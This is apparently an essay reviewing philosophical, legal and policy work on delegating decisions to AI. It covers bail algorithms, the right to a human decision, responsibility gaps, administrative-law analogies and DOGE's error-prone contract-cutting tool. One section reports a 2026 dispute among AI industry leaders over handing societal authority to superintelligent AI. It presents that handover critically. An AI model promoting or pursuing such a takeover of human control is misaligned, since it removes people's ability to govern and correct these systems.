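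Kleinberg and colleagues had a partial answer. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as the strict judges did. The algorithm's choices prevented more failures than the strict judges' did. It was therefore better at picking additional people to jail, but the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the algorithm had released people whom even the lenient judges kept in jail.

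Huq cites another study, by Richard Berk and colleagues, of defendants in domestic violence cases. About 20% of those released were repeat offenders, and the researchers estimated that using machine forecasts could have cut this to 10%. Huq notes that critics dispute whether anyone can predict violence by a particular individual.

Courts usually give the algorithm's prediction to a judge, who may override it. If judges know things the algorithm does not, their overrides should improve on its predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This makes it harder to defend keeping judges in charge for the sake of accuracy. It supports restricting overrides by those judges, but a court that could identify the other 10% would have reason to let them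 keep overriding the algorithm.

These studies tested statistical tools that were trained on court records and are far simpler than the AI systems of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how large a machine's advantage would be now. But they do establish that experienced professionals can be worse than fairly simple software at the predictive part of at least one serious decision about people.

### Who defines "better"

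The New York algorithm was better at predicting who would miss a court date. Whether its decisions would have been better depends on what else bail decisions are supposed to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality. A judge might also release a woman with two small children for the children's sake, even though she is quite likely to miss her hearing. That is a mistake if missed hearings are the only measure, but it may be the right decision if the effect on her children matters too.

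Someone has to choose a measure before human and machine decisions can be compared, so the machine's accuracy cannot show that the measure was right. Perhaps a more capable system could also choose better measures. To find out, people would need to judge its choices by a standard that doesn't come from its success at the original task.

The formal model does not avoid the problem, because it measures value to the principal. A firm might rationally adopt hiring software that saves money and finds competent staff but rejects many equally competent applicants for irrelevant reasons. Under the model, the firm should delegate, which is right from the firm's point of view. But the moral case for letting the better decision-maker decide was that decisions should serve the people they affect, including the applicants. To use the model in that argument, someone would have to count the applicants'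 interests too and decide how much weight to give them. Even if the only goal is fewer mistakes, people may disagree about how to distribute the mistakes between groups.

### A right to a human decision

Some laws partly protect people from machine decisions, whether or not the machine decides better than a person would. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The idea goes back at least to a French law of 1978. Official guidance suggests that Article 22 does not apply if a human meaningfully reviews the decision afterwards, though the regulation does not specify how to judge the quality of a review. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a risk score may not be the deciding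 factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looks for a justification for a general right to a human decision when the state imposes a burden or allocates a benefit, and finds none. He argues that accuracy cannot justify such a right, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can perform. He also does not think people have a strong interest in taking part personally for its own sake. American law gives a criminal defendant the right to choose her lawyer, but the lawyer usually speaks for her, so the law mainly protects her choice of representative. He rejects arguments that the state owes everyone an individual, reasoned judgment, and arguments from the wider effects of machine decisions on society. He does not rely on the word "dignity" alone, noting that a survey of US Supreme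 Court opinions found five different uses of it.

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the defendants it gives a 30% chance of missing court do miss it. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese frames the proposal more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Coglianese adds that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for AI decisions.

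Calibration is measured across many predictions, so it may be of little help to a person the tool is wrong about. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. A better tool would make such errors rarer, but Taylor also needed a way to get hers corrected. Huq's proposal includes due process, which could provide one. He suggests that disputes about human decisions are really about when humans get involved, and her case fits this, since it was enough for a person to check the result afterwards.

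Huq's position is also narrower than his article's title might suggest. He thinks machine decisions are feasible only where the state makes many similar decisions and has enough data about past ones, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. He would not use a machine to evaluate employees if nothing measurable tracks how well they do their jobs, or to make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. By excluding moral judgments, he concedes a good deal to people who want a human author, because many decisions about bail, sentencing and benefits combine a prediction with a moral judgment.

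Someone can reject the right to a human decision without believing that the better decision-maker should decide. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European right has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity, but he still wants the law to foster human agency in ways beyond placing a human in the loop.

### Handing over tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, gives a reason for delegating some decisions that does not require the machine to be more accurate. It concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and the decision-maker has to sacrifice one of them. His example is a physician who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Some philosophers deny that she faces a real dilemma, arguing that she cannot have a duty to do the impossible, or that she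 should simply save the patient who stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher, like Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, thinks this does not fit people's experience of such choices. The physician may have an excellent argument for saving the younger patient and still feel that she has failed the older one.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People may persuade themselves that it was not tragic, which he calls illusionism. They may delegate it to someone else. Or they may make the choice and live with the psychological consequences, which he calls responsibilisation. Illusionism involves self-deception, and responsibilisation can wear down a physician who has to make such choices every week. Delegating to a colleague spares one person largely by burdening another. Danaher argues that delegating to an autonomous machine can do less psychological and moral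 harm. It leaves a responsibility gap, which he thinks people should sometimes accept rather than try to close.

He does not claim that this trade is always a good one, and he warns that some machines make tragic choices harder. A carmaker may have to decide in advance whether its cars should protect passengers or pedestrians when a crash is unavoidable. A driver in the same situation has a fraction of a second and may never think of it as a choice, but the engineers have months to think about whom the car will kill.

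In the hospital, too, delegation may move the burden from the physician to a committee, because someone has to choose the triage rule that the software applies. That committee decides for thousands of patients it will never meet. Relieving the physician may also harm the dead patient's family, who might want someone to answer to them. Danaher acknowledges the worry that people will use machines to escape their duties to compensate and repair. A hospital can reduce this harm by explaining the rule and paying compensation where it is due, even if nobody blames the physician.

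His argument is most convincing when the reasons on each side are so evenly matched, or so hard to compare, that neither choice is better. The machine's accuracy is then no advantage, because there is no right answer to find. But a lottery would also relieve the physician, and it would be easier to explain to the families. An AI system has an advantage over a lottery only if it can identify the cases in which one patient has the stronger claim.

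### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a far larger transfer of decisions, to superintelligent AI systems that would greatly surpass human abilities. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had come to share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. As Mills presents the reasoning, if AI systems had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, for people to insist on staying in control. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less,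 if at all.

The comparison supports handing over driving. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, investigators can count them, and the passenger still chooses where to go. People disagree much more about how a society should distribute wealth or when it should go to war, and no measure like a crash rate can settle those disagreements. The argument moves from delegating one kind of decision to delegating nearly all of them, which in the formal model would require near-perfect agreement in values. A society could not safely find out by trial and error whether it had that agreement.

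Other executives had already begun to object. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he also said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". His colleague Dean Ball had told a Harvard audience in October that much of the industry silently expects machines to take over. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further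 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the Axios report on the day it appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases".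 Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

Axios stood by its reporting, which relied on unnamed sources for the views of Anthropic's employees but on public statements for Amodei's. He had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the original report's framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The February remark fits the distinction between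 tasks and government if "life-critical cases" means driving and surgery, but fits less well if the phrase includes deciding which patients a health service will treat.

Delegating many separate tasks to an AI can also amount to letting it govern. If a state uses an algorithm to recommend bail for every defendant, the algorithm largely determines who is in jail, even though each recommendation looks like a limited task. Writing software raises the same difficulty when the software is the next AI system. Amodei accepts that this task may need limits, and has said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously.

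### Whether accuracy confers authority

In public, at least, Amodei and his critics agree that deciding better does not by itself give AI a right to govern. Ordinary cases support them. Even if a surgeon knows that an operation is a patient's best chance, and the patient is wrong to refuse it, the surgeon may not operate without her consent. A retired judge with an excellent record may not simply start sentencing people again. Her skill is a good reason to appoint her, but her sentences have no force until someone with the power to appoint her does so.

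A defender of this view can accept all this and still say that accuracy is a reason to grant authority. If software would detain fewer people without more defendants missing their trials, legislators ought to let it decide, and if they refuse, they wrong the people who are jailed needlessly. This version of the view is more plausible because it requires legislators to consider the evidence but leaves them to choose whether to let the software decide and what it should aim for.

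This also makes it important who makes the choice. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no one voted for AI companies' attempt to build machines that could replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance. The second claim is a guess about voters, but the first is a fair objection to companies that speak of democratic control while deciding for themselves what to build. Even a vote would not settle every case. A legislature that lets an algorithm decide bail can repeal the law next year, but voters who gave a superintelligent system control that nobody could take back would also be deciding for people too young to vote or not yet born.

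## The view that responsibility belongs to roles and institutions

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can usually claim compensation from the driver's employer, even if no one at head office had any part in the accident. The employer took on this liability when it sent drivers out to work for it, before any accident happened. People who think that responsibility belongs to roles and institutions would treat AI systems in much the same way. They think a society can settle in advance who will answer for what, so it is a mistake to look for a single author behind each decision.

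But an employer's liability is mainly a rule about money, and being liable doesn't mean that someone deserves to pay. Defenders of this view also need to explain why the person in the role should answer for an outcome that nobody controlled or foresaw. Matthias thought there would be a responsibility gap in such cases.

### Tracing a harm to the people who delegated

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, starts with a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver has little control or awareness at the moment of impact, but this does not excuse her, because she gave them up when she chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Porter extends it to delegation. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer controls which room the assistant picks. Giving up control is part of delegating, so losing it cannot by itself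 excuse the person who delegated.

Under Porter's principal-proxy tracing principle, what a system causes is as attributable to the people who decided to delegate to it as if they had acted themselves. The system is their proxy and acts in their place. By "attributable" Porter means that others can fairly ask these people to justify themselves, so her term covers much of what other philosophers call answerability.

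She gives three grounds for the principle. The principals start the task on purpose, the system replaces a person in doing it, and the principals authorise it to act in their name. Starting something is not enough by itself. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder, since the fielder was not standing in for the organiser or acting in the organiser's name.

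Porter applies the principle to an imaginary accident. Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car, which takes a detour to avoid a traffic jam. A small child runs out from behind some parked cars, and the sensors take a few seconds to detect the child because trees are casting striped shadows across the road. The car then prompts Jacinta to take over, but she does not have enough time, and it hits and injures the child.

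Porter traces the injury to three groups of principals. Jacinta handed over the driving, regulators approved such cars for the road, and engineers set the car's goals, chose its training data and tested it. A scientist whose discovery the engineers used is not a principal, because she did not prepare the car to drive in anyone's place.

All three groups must answer for the injury, but they are not necessarily to blame for it. Porter thinks principals escape blame only if they were not negligent, considered moral questions such as who would bear the risk, and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing that risk. The engineers may have been negligent, since dappled sunlight is common and they should have tested for it. The regulators would be to blame if they approved the cars to show off their country's technology rather than to reduce deaths. Jacinta was using an approved car on an approved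 road, but Porter would still blame her to some degree if she took the trip only to enjoy a new toy. If every principal meets all three conditions, nobody is to blame.

This standard seems too strict for Jacinta. People who drive themselves to the shops also endanger pedestrians for convenience, and we do not blame careful drivers for every accident. Porter replies that delegation imposes a special risk, because the machine may do things that no human driver would do, and people may be unable to step in. But if the car is much safer than Jacinta, the child was in less danger than if she had driven, whatever her reason for the trip.

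Matthias could also object that the drunk driver knew she was dangerous, whereas regulators had assured Jacinta that her car was safe. That is a good reason not to blame Jacinta, but a weaker reason to excuse her from answering, since she knew she was letting a machine drive through streets with children in them. Porter's principle is therefore a good reply to the claim that nobody is answerable, but it does not guarantee that there is always someone to blame.

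### Bureaucracies and ethics sinks

Porter's principals are individuals, alone or in teams, and she admits that it may be hard to find each of them. Bureaucracies try to prevent this problem by recording who may decide what and who supervises whom. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue that public offices can keep these lines of responsibility when they use AI.

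They start from the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In return, she bears little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules, as long as she accounts for her conduct. In a democracy, the responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. An official who refuses a housing grant under a rule she dislikes may not be the author of that decision in Walton's sense, and on this view she does not need to be.

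But no set of rules covers every case, so officials need some freedom to interpret the rules. Schmitz and Bryson also think that an office benefits when its staff have different moral outlooks, because they correct one another and sometimes question instructions or expose wrongdoing. If AI took over much of their work, the office might carry out a government's wishes faster but be less able to resist an extreme policy.

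Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they wrongly treat something as a moral agent. Suppose a benefits office tells a woman that "the system" turned down her claim. If she and the staff accept this, nobody looks for the official who should have checked the decision. Schmitz and Bryson argue that such sinks result from design choices rather than from AI as such. The office could have bought software that records how it handled each claim and lets staff check the result. Officials who believe that AI is bound to be opaque may not ask for these features and may end up with software that nobody can check.

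Schmitz and Bryson deny that the office could hold the software itself to account. Accountability relies on lasting aversions, such as an official's fear of losing her job or her liberty. Engineers can make software respond to penalties, but an operator or an attacker can remove that response at any time. Deleting a harmful program may be sensible, but they compare it to swatting a fly, which does not hold the fly responsible. This argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

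The people who answer for the system must want to avoid punishment and have enough discretion to act differently. Employees without that discretion merely absorb blame. The people who answer for the system must also be able to verify that it is working correctly, though they need not understand how it works. For example, if software highlights the points on which two documents conflict, an official can read both documents and check whether it highlighted the right points.

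Schmitz and Bryson think this kind of check is always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. That seems too optimistic about predictions. An official who is told that a child has an estimated 30% risk of coming to harm can read the family's file, but she can't tell from it whether 30% is right. She would need to know what happened in many similar cases, and the office may not have kept track.

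### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures that delegate to expert agencies face a similar problem. The US Congress creates agencies partly because it lacks their expertise, and the judges who review the agencies' decisions often lack it too. An agency may also drift from the purpose Congress gave it. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo looks at how American administrative law handles these problems and what people who delegate to AI could learn from it.

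One lesson is to limit what is delegated. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and on questions of major significance it must explicitly state the powers it is handing over. A housing office could similarly let software rank applicants by medical need but leave its elected council to decide how much medical need should count. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empower them. An equivalent rule for AI would prevent a system from deciding the limits of its own authority.

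Courts can also review decisions that they could not have made themselves. Under hard look review, judges check whether an agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave reasons, even if they cannot tell whether its decision was correct. The agency must give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of afterwards. It must usually also announce a new rule in advance and let the people concerned comment on it. Their comments can add local knowledge that the experts lack.

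Caputo applies these lessons to an AI company deciding how capable a system must be before it needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. People could state the principle and let an AI do the research and propose a threshold. An accountable person would then accept or reject it. Congress similarly sets an agency's purpose and leaves the details to the agency. Walton could accept this arrangement if someone also verified each result.

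The comparison is weakest on reasons. A judge can demand an agency's records and send a decision back to officials who have careers and reputations to protect, whereas an AI system can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo suggests that tools for inspecting AI systems could eventually provide a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. Until they do, requiring reasons will be a weaker safeguard with AI systems than with agencies.

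### Sharing responsibility

Under these proposals, people keep all of the responsibility, but Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, would assign part of it to machines. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour, so a machine can have some without free will or consciousness. They hold people responsible for designing, overseeing and updating the system, and the system responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically. For example, engineers might build a trading program that seeks the highest profit only within ethical limits on where its money comes from and goes. The program needs these limits built in because it acts too fast for a person to supervise each trade.

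The disagreement with Schmitz and Bryson is partly about words. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues leave ultimate responsibility with humans, and calling the program "responsible" seems to mean mainly that it has a job and that people will correct it when it does badly. But the word could still do harm. If a bank tells a customer that its program was responsible for an unethical trade, the bank has created the kind of ethics sink that Schmitz and Bryson warn about.

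Porter thinks that future machines might bear a little moral responsibility, but that this would not excuse the people who delegated to them. She discusses a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's instructions. The lawyer shares responsibility for the tenant's homelessness because she could have refused, but the landlord is still responsible. A machine able to refuse an immoral order would be in a similar position.

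In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) proposes sharing responsibility among humans only, but among far more of them. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that everyone shares a responsibility to identify common problems and discuss how to solve them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops, which argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system, including shoppers and the exploited workers themselves, shares responsibility for changing it, although those with more power can do more.

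Buddeberg's main example is the people who label data for AI developers, often in East Africa and South-East Asia, on very short contracts and for pay at or below subsistence level. There may be no accident to trace and no single person who broke a rule, yet something is wrong that people could change together. She wants this shared responsibility to supplement individual liability, not replace it. It therefore does little to fill the gap that Matthias described, since even if people have a duty to reform the car industry, the injured child's mother still doesn't know who should answer to her. But it gives people other than the principals a reason to ask whether the rules for self-driving cars are fair.

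### Organisations as responsible agents

The organisation itself may also be responsible. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, over and above their members. Defenders of this idea often cite the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. If the company was an agent in its own right, it could bear the remaining responsibility.

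A decision can belong to a group in a way that it does not belong to any member, because a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a hospital committee of three will adopt a piece of software only if it is accurate, fair and lawful. Each member doubts a different one of these conditions, so each opposes adopting it. But if they vote on the conditions separately, each condition passes two to one, and the hospital adopts the software.

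The members are still responsible, since they chose this way of voting and could have objected to the result. List agrees that people can be responsible for what their group does if they carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. But he thinks their shares may not add up to all the responsibility we want to assign.

A group is fit to bear the rest only if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the information it needs and controls what it does. A company with a working ethics committee might qualify. In later work List applies the same conditions to AI. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can make moral judgments or someone has agreed to take over the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to make moral judgments is too onerous. It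 also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. For example, agreeing to pay for a surgical robot's mistakes does not make an insurer responsible for them beyond the payment.

Other theorists also argue that machines could be held responsible, because the law already punishes companies, which are not human. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) call corporate responsibility only a "purported fact", so the argument starts from a disputed premise. Even if companies can be responsible, they have directors who worry about fines and can change how the company works. A machine has no directors, so it may not respond to punishment at all.

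### Taking responsibility

Some philosophers hope that people can close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In earlier work, Kiener assumed that there are such gaps and asked whether someone could become responsible just by saying so, much as a patient gives a surgeon permission by consenting. In *AI and Responsibility*, he rejects the word "gap" and thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead.

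Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command, as a condition of the post. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. The commander's promise cannot make it fitting to blame her if she did nothing wrong, and if she was at fault, she deserves blame even without the promise. The law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, and these are a poor model for war crimes.

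Kiener thinks people can instead take on answerability, either beforehand or after the harm. The commander can commit to explaining to the victims' families what happened and why the army used the weapon, without pretending to be guilty. This seems right, and it fits how people behave after accidents that were nobody's fault. The weakness is that nobody may volunteer. An organisation can deal with this by making it part of someone's job to answer, as long as she can get the information she needs.

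### Whether an organisation can be an author

An organisation can clearly pay damages and appoint someone to answer questions. It is less clear whether it can also be a moral author, which involves judging a decision's ends and standards and defending its reasons. Walton allows for institutional authors, and a hospital could be one if its staff debated a triage rule, wrote down why they chose it and revised it when doctors raised good objections. A firm that bought hiring software because it was cheap, and never discussed what "high performer" meant, has not judged the standard it uses. It may owe compensation to the applicants it wronged, but paying would not make it the author of that standard.

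The hospital committee that voted on three conditions is a harder case. It followed a procedure and could give a reason for each step, but none of its members would defend the result. If a patient's family asked why the hospital used the software, an honest member would have to say that she thought it should not have. The committee could avoid this by holding a final vote on the whole decision and reconsidering if the result conflicted with its earlier votes. An organisation is therefore a more plausible author when some of its people accept its reasons as their own and can change its decisions.

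This does not fully answer Susienka's objection, because a ministry that approved a sentencing rule years ago has not endorsed any particular defendant's sentence. Vallor and Vierkant would add that a company cannot feel the reproach of the people it has harmed. A defender of roles could reply that institutions can create a role for this purpose, as they did with judges. But a defender who says this concedes that for some decisions a person must do more than hold an office.

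### Whether sharing thins responsibility out

If Jacinta, the regulators and the engineers must all answer for the child's injury, each may feel that most of the responsibility belongs to someone else. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether responsibility spread this widely can keep its moral weight. She replies that distributing it is meant to reflect more accurately who contributed to the outcome, not to dilute it, so that front-line users do not become scapegoats and people further up cannot avoid responsibility. That explains the purpose of sharing responsibility, but people may still take a duty less seriously when they share it.

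A better reply is that each person's responsibility does not have to shrink when others share it. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is responsible for the loss of the car, not half of it. Courts sometimes apply the same idea to compensation, letting a victim recover the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then settle the shares among themselves. Porter says, more cautiously, that none of her principals is solely or fully responsible, but that each must answer for their part in the decision and therefore for the harm itself.

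Even if each principal is fully answerable, the child's mother may get no answer. The carmaker can send her to the regulator, which can send her to Jacinta, who knows only that the car was on the approved list. The mother needs one body that must deal with her complaint and has the power to get information from the others. That body need not be blameworthy. A public investigator could do the job, as long as the carmaker and the regulator were required to explain themselves.

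## What makes a delegation deliberate

Porter's principle traces a harm to the people who decided to let a machine act in their place. It fits Jacinta, who chose to ride in a self-driving car, better than it fits a benefits office that starts relying on software during one busy winter and two years later sends out whatever the software proposes. Nobody there decided that software should settle claims, so it is hard to say whom a claimant should question.

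A person can choose to delegate without doing so deliberately. A manager who clicks "accept" on a software update may not know which decisions the update hands to the software or how to take them back.

### Knowing, choosing and undoing

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper of September 2026, proposes five conditions for systems that act on a user's behalf:

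- Authorisation: users can decide which activities to hand over, and can change or withdraw that decision. Using a product or accepting its general terms is not enough.
- Bounded scope: the system has clear limits, such as a spending cap or a class of decisions that needs fresh permission.
- Intelligible oversight: users can reconstruct what the system did, under whose authority and why, though they need not understand its internal workings.
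- Contestability: users can interrupt, revise or refuse what the system does.
- Preserved capacities: users stay involved enough to go on supervising and judging.

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent screen applications, book interviews and send rejections. The firm would meet these conditions if the head of recruitment had chosen to let the agent reject applicants, but only for lacking a licence. Staff would also need a log of the agent's reasons, time to stop a batch of letters, and regular practice reading applications themselves.

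The power to take a decision back depends on that practice. A firm can have the right to switch off its screening software and still be unable to, because the recruiters who knew how to assess applications have left. The evidence that delegation erodes skills is limited so far. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but a survey cannot show which caused the other, and Mateescu acknowledges that this one did not study delegation to agents.

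*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, defines delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation". These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and boundaries, clarify intent, and establish trust between the parties. The paper lists features of a task that should affect how much control the principal keeps. One is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. Another is reversibility. Sending an email is harder to undo than drafting one, so it calls for stricter control. A third is subjectivity, because a person has to keep specifying what she wants when success is a matter of preference. These features help settle how tight the limits should be for a given task, which Mateescu's conditions leave open.

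The part of the definition about transferring responsibility is less convincing. A manager can pass some responsibility to a colleague, but Schmitz and Bryson gave good reasons to doubt that software can take any. When the delegate is an AI system, it is sensible to read this part as requiring the principal to settle which people will be responsible for what.

Both accounts also look at delegation mainly from the principal's side. Mateescu asks whether users can challenge a decision, but a rejected job applicant is not a user. A firm may regard a rejection as reversible because it can send a second letter, but by then the applicant may have taken a worse job in another town.

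Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, doubts that any such scheme can work if people have to write the rules in advance and apply accountability afterwards. Rohde thinks that approach suited machines that replaced physical labour or sped up calculation, but fails once people delegate judgment to agents working at machine speed. This is a serious objection to a list of approved cases, since the firm cannot foresee every unusual application. The objection is weaker against a limit on what the agent may do, because the firm can forbid the agent to send any rejection until a person has looked at the file, whatever the file contains. The firm then gives up much of the speed it was paying for.

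Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, this zone covers almost anything that does not trip a safety filter, so one agent can pass a misunderstanding to another without either querying it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests a less demanding safeguard, in which agents stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. But an agent can only query an ambiguity it notices, so the principal would still depend on the agent's judgment about when to consult her.

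### Judgment delegated and control retained

*New open-access article* (Mühlhoff, 2026) summarises a classification that places each use of a large language model on two scales: how much judgment the user delegates, and how much epistemic control she keeps, which is roughly her command of the knowledge on which the decision rests. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract she has read delegates little judgment and keeps a lot of control. If she asks whether her client should sign a contract she has not opened, she delegates a great deal of judgment and keeps almost no control. The two requests look much alike on the screen, so Mühlhoff studies the prompts themselves, which he calls "delegation artifacts" because they show how people divided the work between themselves and the system.

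He applies the scales to automated grading and to the termination of public contracts, and concludes that in both cases the interface and the institutional setting can hide how much judgment people have delegated.

A teacher who chooses the grading criteria can still hand over much of the judgment to an AI tool. Mühlhoff and Quägwer, in *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, describe Edaira, a German tool in which the teacher defines the criteria and uploads her pupils' texts. The tool returns points for each criterion, an assessment of the language and an overall percentage. A criterion such as "argues convincingly" settles very little until someone decides whether a particular essay meets it, and the teacher has delegated that decision to the tool. *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (Mühlhoff, 2026) reports that when the researchers repeatedly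 entered identical texts with the same criteria, the marks varied by up to 35 percentage points in Edaira and 24 in a similar tool, FelloFish. The criteria therefore did not determine the mark. The teacher can regain control by reading the essay herself, but then the tool has saved her little time.

A 2025 case from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) does worse on both scales. President Trump had ordered a review of all the department's contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. ProPublica, which obtained the code and the prompts, found that he had told the model to mark anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". In the part of the prompt that appears in the Orlando Advocate's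 *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, he instructed the model to spare electronic medical record systems that directly support care. He made that judgment himself but left the model to work out what else patients need.

Epistemic control was low because the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a limit reported in The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. ProPublica, in an account that Truthout republished, reported that the model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had no experience of health care or government, so he was badly placed to notice such errors. He said that he only passed on a list and that nobody terminated a contract "without human review", but many people inside the department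 told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. A reviewer would have restored a good deal of control by reading the whole contract and telephoning the hospital that used it, but very little by skimming the list.

Even an intentional delegation can fail if the people delegating have no authority over the decision. Two DOGE staffers at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums and scholarship, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", short for diversity, equity and inclusion. Tech Policy Press reports that ChatGPT flagged a study of how the plastics industry influenced city policy, giving only "#DEI" as its analysis. The staffers knew what they were asking and meant to act on the answers. But in May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, blocked the grant terminations as unconstitutional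 and found that DOGE officials had no authority to direct them, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

Mühlhoff holds that using a language model is defensible only when people use it as a tool, keep control of the knowledge base, judge independently and can justify the decision. Taken literally, this rules out delegating any decision to a language model, while both Mateescu and *Intelligent AI Delegation* allow such delegation within limits. His standard seems right for a pupil's final mark or a contract that keeps a clinic running. It would be excessive for a restaurant booking, where little depends on who picks the table.

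### Delegation without a decision

Default settings are the simplest way for a system to gain authority that nobody chose to give it. Mateescu's example of a failed authorisation is a system whose powers come from its default settings or from a user's blanket consent. The recruiter's firm might install an update that automatically rejects low-ranked applicants unless someone switches the feature off. Mateescu also describes "background delegation", in which systems keep working with little attention from the user. Calendar.help, an early scheduling assistant, arranged meetings by email, but its users saw most of what it did and could easily correct it. Newer agents can pursue a goal through many steps and services while the user does something else.

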